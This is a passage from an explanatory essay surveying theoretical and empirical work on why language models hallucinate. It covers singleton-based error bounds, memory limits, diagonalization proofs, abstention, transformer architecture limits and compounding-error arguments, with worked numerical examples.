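Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gives too little total probability to the answers it marks valid, scaling those probabilities up would reduce the training penalty, so training pushes the model in that direction until scaling no longer helps. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Their bound therefore applies best to base models.

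### Ten thousand birthdays

Suppose a hypothetical training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only one about that person. The singleton share is 20%, so about one in five further birthday statements from the same sources would be about someone whose birthday was not in the training text.

Now suppose that a base model remembers every birthday it has seen, including those it saw only once, and always answers with a date. If it gets 10,000 new questions in the same mix, it will answer about 8,000 correctly from memory. For the other 2,000 it can only guess, and a guess is right one time in 365. The error rate is:

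0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 0.199

No model that always answers can do better on average, because nothing in the training text connects these people to their birthdays. A model with a worse memory would make more errors.

The inequality gives nearly the same figure. For a person it has never seen, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks all the dates invalid, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies a fifth of the valid answers. Valid answers make up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The answers it marks valid have a total probability of 0.8 both in the model and in the text, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.1 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.195.

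That calculation used a model whose behaviour was known in full. For any model trained on facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ singleton share − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With *N* = 10,000, the third term alone is about 0.90, so the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing, and the 20% is only an estimate. With 100 million birthday statements and the same singleton share, the third term falls to 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum for a calibrated model is 18%.

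The 10,000 in the example is the number of statements, not people. If the text covered 10,000 people, with 2,000 birthdays appearing once and 8,000 appearing five times each, there would be 42,000 statements and the singleton share would be under 5%. Kalai and colleagues' summary, in which 20% of "birthday facts" appear once, is easy to misread on this point. The floor also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. A model will do better if its users ask mainly about celebrities and worse if they ask about their neighbours.

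### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) tested the singleton prediction on models small enough that they could control all the training data. They turned film records into lists of six items, such as an actor, a director and a year, and trained simple models that generate each item based only on the one before it. They varied the singleton share from 0 to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As the share rose, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0 to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

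Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four transformers from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, in which the share of singletons ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models hallucinated less when the data had fewer singletons.

They also tested the role of calibration by deliberately worsening it. In the last stage of training the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. The model became overconfident about these and less likely to generate new ones. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its error rate on direct questions stayed roughly the same. With the GPT-2 models, however, repeating biographies in the last stage increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start of training reduced it, by 8% to 10%.

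These experiments are good evidence that singletons and calibration both matter, in the direction the theory predicts. They don't provide a formula for the error rate of a commercial model. The strength of the relationship varied from model to model, and the transformers were small ones from 2020 or earlier. The results do raise a practical worry about removing duplicates from training text, a common step that turns some repeated facts into singletons.

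### Errors about facts that are not rare

The singleton bound cannot explain errors about well-documented facts, such as Harry Shearer's nationality. Kalai and Vempala make this point about academic references. Authors, universities and indexes all list published papers, so most titles should appear several times in a large training text. There is therefore no statistical reason for models to invent titles, yet they have invented many.

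Kalai and colleagues list several other causes of error. A model may copy errors from its training text, receive questions unlike anything in that text, or be a poor fit for the task. Their simplest example of a poor fit is an old kind of model that chooses each word using only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same phrase with "He", it uses only "out of", so it treats both prompts the same, though one should end with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. This kind of error depends on the model's design, and a better design removes it.

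Limited memory is another possible cause. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied a system that is given every fact it will need but cannot store them all exactly. The system receives a plausible statement and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be one of those facts. The facts follow no pattern and are rare among plausible statements. Every other statement counts as false, so there are no unseen truths, which removes the cause that Kalai and Vempala identified.

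For a fact with score *x*, the penalty is −ln x, and for a non-fact it is −ln(1 − x). One might expect a system that is short of memory to forget some facts, or to give middling scores to statements it is unsure about. Guo and Li proved that the most efficient system does neither. It gives every fact the same high score and most non-facts a score of zero, but it gives the remaining non-facts, a fraction *q* of them, the same high score as the facts. The memory this takes is:

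bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

Each extra bit per fact therefore halves the share of non-facts that pass as facts.

Suppose a system has to recognise 10,000 valid serial numbers of 13 digits each. There are ten trillion possible numbers, and storing the exact list would take about 31 bits per valid number. With only 10 bits for each, the system accepts all the valid numbers but also 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024, of the invalid ones, which is nearly ten billion numbers.

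Raising the confidence threshold cannot filter out these invalid numbers, because they have the same score as the valid ones. If the system instead used its memory differently and rejected half of the valid numbers, the same 10 bits per number could reduce false acceptances to about one in four million. As the number of possible statements grows, though, removing every false acceptance requires either unlimited memory or rejecting every statement.

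To test this, Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The model with one parameter per string scored some non-facts as high as facts, although its scores were more spread out than the theory predicts. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on serial numbers and real ISBNs. Its scores came within 14% to 22% of the theoretical minimum memory for the errors it made, and its earlier training did not make it better on ISBNs than on random numbers.

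Guo and Li argue that even a model with billions of parameters can run short of memory for rare facts, because these compete for space with grammar and reasoning, which reduce the training penalty more and so take precedence. This is plausible, but their experiments don't measure how much space a large model gives to rare facts, and the models they tested only had to judge strings, not answer questions. If the result carries over to large models that answer questions, it would help to explain why probes have trouble detecting errors that a model makes confidently. It would also apply to any other system with too little memory for the facts, including one that replaced the transformer.

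### New statements and false ones

Even if calibration forces a model to hallucinate, giving up calibration cures the problem only if the model also gives up innovation, as Das and Srivastava (2026) showed in *Innovation*. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training text, and call it an "almost characterization" of hallucination because each nearly implies the other.

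One direction is simple. In Kalai and Vempala's framework the training text contains no falsehoods, so a false statement must be a new one. In the other direction, suppose that at most *K* statements are true, that |U| statements are absent from the training text, and that the model has no way of telling which of these are true. Then, on average:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/|U|)

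When true statements are rare, *K*/|U| is close to zero and nearly every new statement the model makes is false. A calibrated model makes new statements whenever its training text omits a substantial share of the facts, so it will very probably hallucinate, which is Kalai and Vempala's result. An uncalibrated model very probably will too, unless it only repeats statements from its training text.

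Under Kalai and Vempala's weaker assumptions, the bound becomes useless once the training text is large enough, so enough text might still have ended hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds, which are based on innovation, do not weaken as the text grows. A model that still produces new statements will probably produce some falsehoods, however much text it trains on.

This conclusion depends on an unusual definition, which Das and Srivastava state openly. They define a fact as any statement that the source of the training text can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true. By that standard, a correct answer to a sum is a hallucination if nobody has written it down. The result fits birthdays and lunches much better than reasoning, where a model can work out that a new statement is true.

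Science lies in between, because known materials make some untested ones more plausible than others without establishing which exist. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theory to such cases by dropping the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It adds a "frontier" of candidates, each with a probability of being true between two limits, α and β. Among the candidates a model proposes, the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations must then lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, one hallucination for each discovery.

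Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given elements and properties. They counted a discovery when a model produced the exact formula of a material that entered a public database after the training data ended. Both models made more discoveries when more of their training examples were singletons, even when the researchers kept the variety of the training data fixed. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, its hallucinations increased along with its discoveries.

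A singleton in that experiment was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appeared in only one training example. The theory is about single facts, so the experiment tests it only indirectly. But it does suggest that removing rare examples to prevent hallucination would reduce the model's ability to propose anything new.

### What abstaining costs

Neither the 2023 paper nor its successor claims that every language model must hallucinate, despite the 2023 paper's title. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

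The birthday example shows how such a system escapes the bound. Suppose the model gives a date for everyone it has seen and says "I don't know" about everyone else. In the training text, a date always follows the question. The answers that the model marks valid then have a total probability of 1 in the model but only 0.8 in the text, so δ is 0.2 and the lower bound disappears. The model avoids hallucinating because it no longer matches the text. Pretraining discourages this, because writers rarely put "I don't know" where a birthday belongs. Developers have to teach the model to say "I don't know" in post-training, and the result depends heavily on whether they reward that answer.

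With perfect knowledge of its own ignorance, the model would lose almost nothing by abstaining. Real models have only a rough signal, such as the familiarity of a name in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The last row of this table supposes that a model abstains on 90% of the people it has never seen but also, by mistake, on 5% of those it knows:

| Policy on 10,000 birthday questions | Answered | Right | Wrong |
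|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 10,000 | 8,005 | 1,995 |
| Abstain on exactly the unseen people | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Abstain using an imperfect signal | 7,800 | about 7,600 | about 200 |

Using the imperfect signal removes nine tenths of the errors, but also about 400 right answers. The right choice depends on the use. A doctor checking a dose would probably accept that loss, while someone playing a quiz would rather have the guesses.

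### What more data changes

As the training text grows, some unseen facts appear in it and some singletons are repeated, so the error floor falls. How fast it falls depends on how long the tail of rare facts is. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items are very common and many are rare, as with words in a language, a constant fraction of the distinct items often appears just once, however large the sample becomes. The bound instead uses singletons as a share of all statements, which falls as the text grows, but can fall slowly.

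Suppose the number of times a person's birthday appears in a text is proportional to r^−1.25, where *r* is the person's rank from most to least mentioned. The singleton share shrinks roughly as N^−0.2, where *N* is the amount of text. If the share starts at 20%, a hundred times as much text reduces it to about 8%, and ten thousand times as much to about 3%. With a steeper decline of r^−2 and the same starting share, a hundred times as much text reduces it to 2%.

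These figures are also based on a fixed set of facts, even as the amount of text grows. But people are born and do new things every day, and most of what happens to them appears in one document or in none.

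## Proofs that no computable system can avoid every error

The singleton bound depends on which facts appear in the training text. A broader claim is that models would hallucinate even with unlimited data and memory, because no computer program can answer every question correctly. The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024).

### A truth that contradicts every model

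Xu and colleagues avoid defining truth in the real world by working in a "formal world", where a ground truth function *f* gives every possible question exactly one correct answer. They treat a language model as another function from questions to answers. Both functions are computable, meaning a program can work out the answer to any question in a finite time. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one of the infinitely many questions differently from *f*.

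The proof uses diagonalization, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models and a list of questions, and builds a truth that disagrees with the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. In this invented example, all the answers are numbers, and the truth is always one more than the answer in bold:

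| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **6** | 3 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **2** |
| Constructed truth | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Each model in the table is wrong about one question and right about the other two. The table can include infinitely many models, provided that a program can list them. Xu and colleagues list each model many times, once for each number of training examples it might have seen, so a model still makes an error after further training.

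Their second theorem is that every model makes infinitely many errors. The truth for each question now has to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. For question 3, those answers are 3 and 2, so the truth might be 4. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, model 2 about every question from the second onwards, and model 3 from the third onwards.

### From the formal world to the real one

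In this construction, the truth depends on what the models say. If question 1 asked how many legs a spider has and model 1 answered eight, the correct answer in that world would be nine. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, mocks this with a tester who asks for 1 + 1. When the model answers 2, the tester says the answer is 3, and once the model learns to say 3, the tester changes it to 4.

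The constructed truth is also computable, so some program outside the list answers every question in that world correctly. Xu and colleagues cover such programs by applying the proof to a list that contains only one model. Every model therefore errs in some world, but that world may differ from model to model. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that a single truth can make every computable model err infinitely often. No program can compute that truth, because such a program would be a model with no errors.

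Xu and colleagues extend their result to real models, arguing that the formal world is part of the real one. They told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, that for any language model, "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". The theorem doesn't quite prove this, because the function it supplies may be unrelated to anything people ask about.

Some real questions do have the required form. Suppose a programmer has a copy of a model that always gives the same answer to the same question. She writes a program that shows the model the program's own code and asks, "Will this program print 'yes'?" The program prints "yes" if the model answers "no", and otherwise prints "no". Either answer is wrong about a plain fact. A second system could get the answer right by running the program, but the programmer could write another program to defeat that system.

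Users are unlikely to ask such questions, and they complain about other kinds of errors. Nature's *AI hallucinations can't be stopped* (2025) describes a chatbot that agreed with a user who wrongly named helium, instead of hydrogen, as the lightest element. Looking up an element or a birthday takes almost no computation, and Xu and colleagues say their proof does not explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities.

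The experiment by Xu and colleagues doesn't close this gap. They asked five models from the Llama and GPT families, including a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, to list every string of a given length made from the letters *a* and *b*. The best models managed length six, and none managed seven. Xu and colleagues had predicted eventual failure because the list doubles with each extra letter, so at some point a model won't have enough time to write it. But the list for length seven has only 128 strings, or 896 letters, and every model had room to write that much, so something other than the predicted limit must have caused the failures.

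### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

The number of questions a model would get wrong is a poor guide to how often it is wrong. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and question *i* with probability 1/2^i. A model that is wrong about question 21 and every later question is wrong about infinitely many questions. The chance that a user asks one of them is:

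1/2²¹ + 1/2²² + 1/2²³ + … = 1/2²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

That is one error in about a million answers. Another model that was wrong only about question 1 would mislead half its users.

Suzuki and colleagues built their reply on this difference. They defined the hallucination probability as the chance that a question drawn at random from the mix users ask gets an unacceptable answer. They proved that one training method can bring this probability arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the truth is and whatever the mix of questions. The method needs enough training examples from the same mix, all with acceptable answers. This theorem and the one about infinitely many errors both hold for the same models.

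The training method is rote memorization. The system stores every question in its training data with its answer, and returns a blank for any other question. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings as long as "who wrote the hobbit". If 99.5% of questions were no longer than that, the formula in the proof would require more than 10³⁴ training examples to get the hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this exponential growth in the data required without making assumptions about language.

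Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee is therefore as remote from practice as the theorem it counters, and it is not evidence that real models will become reliable. They claim only that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not diagonalization. That seems right. Missing birthdays, for example, are a shortage of data, which developers can do something about.

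### How the theorems treat "I don't know"

Suzuki and colleagues count the memorizing system's blanks as hallucinations, because a blank need not be an acceptable answer. Since its training examples contain no errors, blanks are the only mistakes it makes. If a blank counted as "I don't know", this system would never hallucinate, even though under the theorem it errs on infinitely many questions.

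The formal definition in *Hallucination is Inevitable* has the same effect. Under it, "I don't know" is an error unless it is the one correct answer. In discussing practical implications, however, Xu and colleagues say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but that once it answers any question outside its training data, it will hallucinate in some formal world. But a model that answers 932 to "347 + 585" is wrong only in worlds with a different arithmetic.

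*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) offers a similar proof but is stricter about abstention. In its example, the model is asked for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. Any sentence it produces fails to meet the request, and silence or refusal also counts as failure. It may be fair to say that refusal fails the task, but it isn't a false statement.

Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid answer, and they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their question-answering database with a calculator is computable, so the diagonal proof applies to it. It "hallucinates" in the formal sense whenever it declines a question, yet if its entries are correct, it never tells a user anything false. They apply the same reasoning to problems that are too hard to compute. If a user asks the system to decrypt a message that no practical program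 can decrypt, it can say it doesn't know.

Computability theory limits how many questions a system can answer without error, even if the system may abstain. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers systems that reply "yes", "no" or "abstain", and counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination. Suppose a system must say "yes" to every statement that the standard axioms of arithmetic prove and "no" to every statement that they refute, but may abstain on the rest. Imamura uses a classical theorem to show that no program that always gives one of these three replies can do this.

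A program could search through all possible proofs, from the shortest upwards. The search will eventually find a proof or refutation of any statement the axioms settle, but it will never end for a statement they don't settle, so the program needs a rule for when to stop and abstain. Whatever the rule, some proofs will be too long to find before the program stops. A system that never answers falsely must therefore sometimes abstain on a question that a longer search would have settled.

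Imamura points out that this limit doesn't apply to some parts of mathematics. For example, a known procedure can always determine whether a statement about whole numbers is true if the statement uses addition but not multiplication. The limit also doesn't apply to a finite list of birthdays or court rulings, because a program can search the whole list.

### Learning from the past in an open world

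Bowen Xu, a researcher at Temple University, thinks hallucination is inevitable for a reason unrelated to diagonalization. He objects that real questions and answers have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many, and a training set could in theory include them all. He also objects that "I don't know" can differ from the correct answer without being wrong.

His own argument starts from the fact that a language model learns from a finite number of examples and must then handle new cases. Many different rules fit the same examples but give different answers in other cases. The "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning imply that, without some assumption about the new cases, nobody can say which rule will do better. In a "closed world", the future resembles the past closely enough for more data to make errors rare. In an "open world", space, time and the range of tasks have no fixed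 bounds, and nothing guarantees that the future will resemble the past. A well-known illustration, often credited to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, is a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day and expects this to continue, until it is slaughtered.

Bowen Xu separates three kinds of error:

- **Outdated knowledge.** A system says that the capital of China is Chang'an, which was once true. He does not count this as hallucination.
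- **Type I hallucination.** A system contradicts something in its own training data. He considers this correctable in principle, because the data is finite, although Guo and Li's work on limited memory suggests that correcting it could be expensive.
- **Type II hallucination.** A system extends what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. He considers this inevitable in an open world.

He rejects abstention as a cure for Type II errors because it would also end useful inference. A system that has the facts 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2 without being given the answer. A second model trained to catch the first one's errors would not be a cure either, because it would also get some new cases wrong.

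He concludes that people should tolerate hallucination as a by-product of the ability to generalize, much as they accept optical illusions in human vision. He argues that developers should build systems that keep revising what they have learned, and should make the remaining errors understandable to people, perhaps by using representations closer to human concepts. He accepts that in restricted fields, more data and careful tuning can often make hallucinations rare or negligible.

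The argument shows that no learner can be certain about new cases, but a learner can say that it is uncertain. A turkey that thought breakfast was only probable would still be surprised, but it would not have presented a falsehood as fact. A system that abstains could also answer some new questions, such as 1 × 2, while declining to guess a stranger's birthday, though Bowen Xu's example assumes it must refuse them all. Even a well-calibrated system that answers only when it is 99% sure will be wrong in about one of every hundred answers it gives at that confidence. This is a good reason to tolerate occasional mistaken inferences from a robot on an unfamiliar planet, one of Xu's examples, but not to tolerate invented court rulings, since a search of the records can show whether a ruling exists.

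### No exemption for new designs

Neither argument is a reason to prefer a new paradigm. The proof by Xu and colleagues does not refer to transformers, next-token prediction or any particular training method. It covers a model that checks its own work, and also a group of models that vote on an answer, because the group is itself a computable function. Imamura states that a system may be neural, symbolic, rule-based or a hybrid, so Marcus's proposed combination of neural networks with rules and databases is subject to the same limit. Bowen Xu's argument applies to anything that learns from experience, including people.

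Xu and colleagues make an exception for models that use outside knowledge, such as a search engine or database, because these models get information about the truth from something other than training examples. But a model with a fixed database is still a computable function, so diagonalization can construct a truth that contradicts it. A model with outside knowledge escapes the proof only if that knowledge depends on the truth in question, as when the model, which could be a transformer, can consult someone who knows the answer.

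### From "some errors" to "frequent errors"

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states the diagonal result carefully, saying that there will always be specific questions on which a given model hallucinates. It does not follow that anyone will ask them. Xu and colleagues go further and claim, as a "direct corollary" of their result, that language models without outside aids cannot automatically make safety-critical decisions. The same reasoning would rule out any computer program, including the software that has controlled railway signals for decades. Whether a program is safe enough depends on how often it fails at its own task.

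An article from IMD, a business school, describes an AI system that invents a financial figure and cites a nonexistent regulatory case, and calls this "a Gödelian inevitability". That doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem. Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, it leaves some statements neither proved nor refuted. The theorem doesn't force anyone to assert a falsehood, and the article allows that a system could say "I don't know" instead. The theorem also has no bearing on a company's revenue, which is recorded in the company's accounts.

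News reports have made the same leap from research that doesn't use computability theory. According to Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI said AI will never stop hallucinating. The article quotes Computerworld, which blamed "fundamental mathematical constraints that cannot be solved through better engineering". But the paper they were covering, by Kalai and colleagues, describes a system that never hallucinates and recommends changing how developers score their models.

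## Limits specific to transformers and word-by-word generation

If hallucination comes from a feature specific to transformers, or to writing one token at a time, replacing that feature might fix it. Critics have proposed several such faults. A transformer may do too little computation to answer hard questions, it may be unable to combine two facts in one step, and its small mistakes may compound as an answer gets longer.

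### A fixed amount of work per token

A transformer does the same amount of arithmetic before producing its first token on any two prompts of equal length, whereas a person can spend longer on a harder question. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, counted the operations in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The total was 109,243,372,873 for any 17-token prompt, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable energy or for a number whose square is four times its double minus twelve.

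Their general formula gives about N² × d operations for a transformer that reads *N* tokens, each represented by a list of *d* numbers, because attention compares every token with every other. The formula describes how the work grows in very long prompts. For 17 tokens, it gives less than a million operations. Most of the measured total comes from running each token through the network's parameters, which takes about 6.4 billion operations per token.

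Sikka and Sikka combine the formula with the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem is roughly that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in much less, whatever the program. They conclude that a language model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if a task needs more operations than the model performs.

Sikka and Sikka extend this argument to AI agents that check each other's work. Suppose one agent proposes a round trip through 20 cities, and a second has to confirm that no shorter trip exists. There are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, round trips. Even at one operation per trip, comparing them all would take over 500,000 times as many operations as Llama performs on a 17-token prompt. They infer that agents cannot, in general, verify each other's work on such tasks.

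That count is for the slowest method. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a faster one, which finds the shortest trip by combining shorter stretches and takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. For 20 cities this is about 420 million steps, far fewer than 109 billion. Llama might well fail anyway, because it would have to learn the method and fit it into a fixed sequence of layers, but the operation count alone doesn't show that it must. Many other checks are much easier than the task itself. Finding the factors of a very large number can take years, while multiplying them to check takes a moment.

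Another of Sikka and Sikka's examples doesn't work at all. They treat multiplying two square tables of numbers as too much computation for a transformer, because the usual method takes n³ multiplications for tables with *n* rows. But the prompt has to contain both tables, so its length N is at least 2n² tokens, and N² is at least 4n⁴. For tables with 100 rows, N² is at least 400 million, while the usual method takes one million multiplications.

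The argument does show that, for every model, some problems are too large to answer in a single step. The same is true of any program that must stop after a fixed number of operations, and here too a model could abstain.

### Finding a grandmother in one step

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, found a limit that depends more closely on how attention works. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of *n* people, then the mother of each of those women, and asks who John's maternal grandmother is. The answer takes two lookups, and the second depends on the result of the first, which mathematicians call function composition.

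In a single transformer layer, the token "John" in the question gathers information from all the other tokens at once. It can give most weight to the sentence "John's mother is Helen", but it has to gather information from the second list at the same time, before it can use the fact that Helen is the relevant woman. The information from the second list must therefore be enough to answer the question for any woman on it.

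Peng and colleagues turn this into a puzzle about three people. Grace knows the first list, Faye knows the second, and Xavier has to name the grandmother. Faye may send Xavier a message, but she doesn't know which woman he will need to look up, so she has to send the whole list, which takes about n log₂ n bits. A layer has *H* attention heads, which gather information separately. If each head passes on *d* numbers and a scaling factor, with *p* bits for each, Faye's message can contain only H(d + 1)p bits. When this is too few, the layer's chance of a wrong answer, averaged over all possible lists, is at least:

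(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n)

A hypothetical layer with 16 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has a capacity of 16 × (64 + 1) × 16 = 16,640 bits. A list of 1,000 women needs about 10,000 bits, so the theorem doesn't apply. A list of 2,000 needs about 21,900 bits, so the layer must be wrong at least 8% of the time. For 10,000 women, the minimum error rate is 29%.

Commercial models have dozens of layers, so one layer can find Helen and a later one can find her mother. Peng and colleagues say that their proof fails in this case. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the approach by showing that a longer chain of lookups is hard for a transformer with a given number of layers. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for a single layer of a state-space model, a rival design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary,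 so switching to that design would not remove the problem.

Peng and colleagues also show that a transformer with any fixed number of layers needs very little working memory for its calculation, an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Some puzzles probably need more, such as deciding whether a series of permitted moves leads from a starting position to a goal. This limit depends on an unproven but widely accepted conjecture, and it applies only to puzzles above some unknown size. Peng and colleagues call such results "mere warnings".

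The paper includes real failures from before 21 January 2024. In one prompt, Aig is the son of Bef, and Caf is the son of Aig. Asked whether Aig has any grandchildren, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard all answered yes, though the prompt doesn't contain that information. The paper's theorem about single layers can't explain this mistake, because the prompt contains only two facts and the models had many layers and could reason step by step.

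A model can also avoid the single-layer limit by writing down the intermediate answer. Once it has written "John's mother is Helen", it can start the next lookup from Helen. Longer chains need more written steps. Peng and colleagues prove that for a single layer the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). With the constant in their proof, however, the invented layer would need ten steps only for lists of about 16 billion entries.

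### When small errors multiply

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, made the best-known argument against word-by-word generation. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

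If each token independently has a 0.001 chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being correct. At 5,000 tokens, the chance is under 1%. LeCun wrote that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the argument assumes the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview with Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By September 2025 he mentioned the assumption on his slide but drew the same conclusion, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

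Suppose errors come in bursts of ten, because one wrong word leads to others. The average error rate is still 0.001, but a burst begins only about once in 10,000 tokens. More answers are then completely correct, while the faulty ones contain more mistakes.

Now suppose instead that errors are independent but the model can repair them. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. If *r* is the chance per token of getting back on track, the chance of being on track after *n* tokens is:

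r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − r − e)ⁿ

With *r* = 0.01, a repair takes 100 tokens on average. The second term soon vanishes, and the chance settles at 0.01/0.011, or about 91%, however long the answer gets.

| Assumption, with *e* = 0.001 | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, permanent errors | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Bursts of ten errors | 90% | 37% |
| Errors repaired after 100 tokens on average | 91% | 91% |

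The last row shows the chance that the answer is on track when it ends, even if it went wrong earlier. That is the right measure for a calculation, where only the result matters, but not for a biography, where an earlier false sentence remains in the text. Miranda suggests testing whether this model fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, but reports no results.

LeCun's argument also depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. If an answer still counts as correct when the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the mistaken token didn't leave the set, because a correct continuation remained possible. Only mistakes that the model never corrects should count towards *e*, and nobody can work out how common those are from the design alone.

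Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, carry most of the risk. With *k* key tokens, their formula is:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If every answer depended on 90 such tokens, however long it was, and the other tokens were almost never wrong, reliability would stop falling with length. But if the number of such tokens, *k*, is always 9% of the total, *n*, reliability still falls exponentially, only more slowly. They assume that *k* grows more slowly than *n*, yet they also describe the ratio as stable, and these can't both be true as answers get longer. They acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the error rates for both kinds of token together on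 one benchmark.

LeCun's formula also explains many ordinary hallucinations poorly. It implies that short answers are the safest, but a model can invent Tomas Wrede's birthday in a few tokens.

### Adding up a long list of numbers

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors build up in practice. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, a model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The prompt contained all the facts and the plan, so a model could fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly.

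The models first tested answered without writing out any reasoning. Most got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversations so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a history without errors, but they too were less accurate after one with errors. This is probably because pretraining rewards continuing a text in the same pattern. For these models, LeCun's formula overestimates accuracy, because each error makes the next one more likely.

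Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether all their earlier answers were right or all were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models toward correct results instead of likely continuations. The models also worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers. Both explanations involve training or the way developers manage the conversation, and neither requires replacing the transformer.

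Sinha and colleagues then tested how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, could add over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's score would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps.

The same assumptions can make small improvements look more valuable. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it completes with probability *s* has about this many steps:

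H = ln s / ln p

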